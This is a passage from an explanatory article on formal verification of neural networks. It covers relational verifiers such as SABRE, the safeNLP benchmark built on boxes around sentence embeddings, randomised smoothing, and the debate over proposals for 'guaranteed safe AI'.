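Katz and colleagues used the same construction for *global robustness*, which concerns every pair of nearby inputs rather than the neighbourhood of one chosen input. It requires that if each coordinate of the two inputs differs by at most δ, each score differs by at most ε. It cannot require both inputs to receive the same label, because any network with more than one label would fail at the boundary between labels. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks, partly because of the extra ReLUs and partly because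 the input region is no longer small.

Bounding each copy separately gives a loose bound on the difference between their outputs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1 and differ by at most 0.1. The outputs ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) each lie between 0 and 1, so separate bounds allow a difference of up to 1. The actual difference cannot exceed 0.1, because a ReLU never increases the difference between two numbers. Newer tools therefore also keep bounds on the difference at each node.

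SABRE, a verifier introduced by Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, splits queries into two cases, d ≥ 0 and d ≤ 0, where d is the difference between the two sums entering a ReLU. The difference between the outputs lies between 0 and d in the first case, and between d and 0 in the second. Without the split, the straight-line relaxation allows a nonzero output difference even when d is 0.

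SABRE is not complete, however. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) returns x, so if x₁ exceeds x₂ by 0.1, the outputs also differ by 0.1. But SABRE's bounds allow each of the two ReLUs to contribute a difference of 0.1, giving a total of 0.2, even after the split. The bound would become exact if SABRE also split on which ReLUs are active in each copy, but it splits only on differences.

Fukuda and colleagues compared SABRE with RaVeN, an earlier tool that computes the same kind of bounds without splitting. Of 230 ACAS Xu queries, RaVeN settled 42 and SABRE settled another 67, within seven minutes each. Two versions that split on individual ReLUs settled only 12 and 9 queries that RaVeN had not. Across all 817 queries, which included four sets of image queries, RaVeN and SABRE together settled 319, or 39%.

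Splitting on individual ReLUs sometimes worked better than splitting on differences. On networks that classify small photographs, SABRE settled 23 additional queries, while the two versions that split on individual ReLUs settled 28 and 31. Those versions did best when the two pictures had to be very similar, but SABRE did best when they could differ more.

"Global" has a narrow meaning in the image queries. Both pictures must lie in a box around one chosen picture, with each pixel value within 12/256 of the original. A proof therefore covers all pairs of nearby pictures in that box, but none outside it.

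### Boxes around sentences

Text poses another difficulty because sentences are not numbers, and no sentence lies halfway between two others. Programs that process text usually begin with an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a language model calculates from a sentence. The model is trained to give similar lists to sentences with similar meanings.

The competition's safeNLP benchmark, with 1,080 queries, applies verification to such lists. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, describe the method behind it. They used two collections of sentences. One contains questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, such as "Are you a robot?", which some laws require a chatbot to answer truthfully. The other contains medical questions. For each sentence, they:

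1. produced variants by adding typing errors, changing words and asking a language model to rephrase it;
2. converted the sentence and its variants into embeddings;
3. drew the smallest box that contains all the embeddings;
4. asked a verifier whether a small classifier gives every point in the box the right label.

The boxes have 30 dimensions, and the classifier has 128 ReLUs and about 4,200 parameters. The smallest embedding model in the later experiments has 22 million parameters. The verifier does not analyze the embedding model, so a proof does not establish whether a new sentence with the same meaning will fall inside the box.

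Casadio and colleagues measured how often this happens. In each cell of the table, the first figure is for the questions about machines and the second is for the medical questions. ERAN, a fast incomplete verifier, produced the proofs for a classifier with ordinary training.

| Region around each sentence | Regions proved | Variants that fall inside some region |
|---|---|---|
| Cube, each number may change by 0.005 | 88.7%, 97.9% | 1.95%, 0.09% |
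| Cube, each number may change by 0.05 | 0%, 5.0% | 38.5%, 28.5% |
| Box around variants of the sentence | 1.8%, 50.1% | 47.7%, 28.7% |

The smallest cubes were the easiest to verify, but together they contained only 10 of the 11,209 variants of the medical questions. They would look like the best choice if cubes were compared only by the share of proofs.

Better training and a complete verifier improved the results for the boxes. After Casadio and colleagues trained the classifier on the worst points in each box, Marabou proved 45% of the boxes for questions about machines and 82% for medical questions. In a later experiment with more varied rephrasings, the verified boxes contained 21.65% and 70.6% of the variants, respectively. These seem to be the same variants that defined the boxes, which would explain why the figures are close to the shares of boxes proved, 21.89% and 73.47%. If so,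 the figures are weak evidence about new sentences.

Checking the listed variants doesn't require a proof. The later experiment had about 16 variants of each medical question, and running the classifier on all of them takes a fraction of a second. A proof adds information only about unlisted sentences that fall inside the box.

A box can also contain sentences with a different meaning. It includes every combination of the extreme values in its 30 dimensions, so it has over a billion corners, most of them probably far from any sentence. One sentence inside the verified boxes for questions about machines was "You a chump". Such cases seem rare, since at most 3 of 3,400 boxes contained a sentence with the wrong label, but Casadio and colleagues could count only the sentences they tried.

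People do not always agree on which sentences belong together, either. Two annotators judged whether the label still applied in 290 pairs of original and altered sentences, and their agreement was low (0.29, where 1 is perfect). Some of the rephrasings were poor. The language model turned "Hair loss!" into "Baldness is upon thee!" and rewrote a question about a missed menstrual period as one about a lost object.

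The benchmark also leaves out half of the requirement, because its queries test only whether the classifier recognises the relevant questions, not whether it rejects other sentences. A classifier that accepted everything would pass all 1,080 queries. Training on the boxes can make a network accept more sentences that it should reject. With the largest embedding model, this training raised the share of questions about machines that the classifier recognised from 87% to 99.8%, but it also raised the share of accepted sentences that were not such questions from 3% to 40%.

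### Proofs about language models

A proof about safeNLP's classifier covers only that classifier. Casadio and colleagues suggest using verified classifiers as filters, which would catch a medical question before it reaches a chatbot, but the chatbot's own answers would remain unverified.

Some methods do analyse larger parts of a language system. One approach lists permitted synonyms for each word and proves that no combination of replacements changes a classifier's label. If each word in a 20-word sentence has four synonyms, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sentences. Testing them all is impractical, but interval arithmetic can cover them by putting a box around the embeddings of each word and its synonyms. The requirement is precise because anyone can tell from the lists which sentences the proof covers, but the proof does not cover sentences with a different structure.

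Researchers have extended such proofs to transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, but exact guarantees become difficult to prove as the networks grow. Many queries remain unresolved even for the competition's small vision transformers.

*Randomised smoothing* works with much larger models, including the chatbot Alpaca. It runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote. If the majority is large enough, a small change to the input cannot change the result. The guarantee applies to the voting system, not to the model alone, and it has a small probability of being wrong because the votes come from a sample.

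All these guarantees concern a choice among a few labels. A chatbot produces a score for each possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text and runs again. One could write a region in which a particular word has a low score. But whether an answer "gives no harmful medical advice" depends on the meaning of the whole answer and on who is asking, since a dose that is right for an adult can be dangerous for a child. No one has expressed this requirement as inequalities on the scores.

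### The dispute over "guaranteed safe AI"

Some researchers nevertheless want proofs about far more capable AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Reluplex co-creator Clark Barrett, argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that tests cannot give enough assurance for systems that could cause great harm. They propose an approach with three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm instead of an absolute proof.

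The closed-loop analyses of aircraft in the previous section already have this form. Their world model is the equations of motion plus the assumptions about the pilot and the intruder, and their specification is a minimum separation. The dispute is about whether anyone can write a world model and a specification for an AI system that gives advice, writes software or designs molecules.

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the world models are out of reach. Formal proofs work on fully specified rules and symbols, and physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of such rules. Even with complete rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Dickson adds that engineers have understood these limits for decades, and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of the approach have mostly dismissed them.

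In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection to proposals that depend on formal models of biology. He says these proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists do not yet know what much of our genetic material does. He supports using AI to write formally verified software, but does not consider this a substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks developers who built such software instead of generally capable AI could not compete.

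Supporters of the programme accept many of the specific difficulties but draw different conclusions. They expect AI to make proofs and verified software much easier to produce, and they think defences against powerful adversaries will need mathematical guarantees. They also point out that sceptics have dismissed formal methods before, notably in a well-known 1979 paper, and that these methods have since proved useful for software and cryptography.

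A world model also doesn't have to predict everything exactly. Julian and Kochenderfer allowed a pilot's acceleration to vary within a range and proved safety for every value in it. The same approach could work for other uncertain quantities, but a wider range makes the property harder to prove, as it did for them. Someone must also know which quantities matter and how far they can vary, which is much harder for the effects of a new molecule than for an aircraft's acceleration.

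The prediction that proofs will take less work looks sound, as AI systems have become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. This helps more when people can already state the requirement, as they can for a sorting program or an encryption protocol, than when they can't. Today's verifiers can determine within two minutes whether any given ACAS Xu network satisfies property 2, but not whether COC should ever have the worst score when the intruder is ten miles away.
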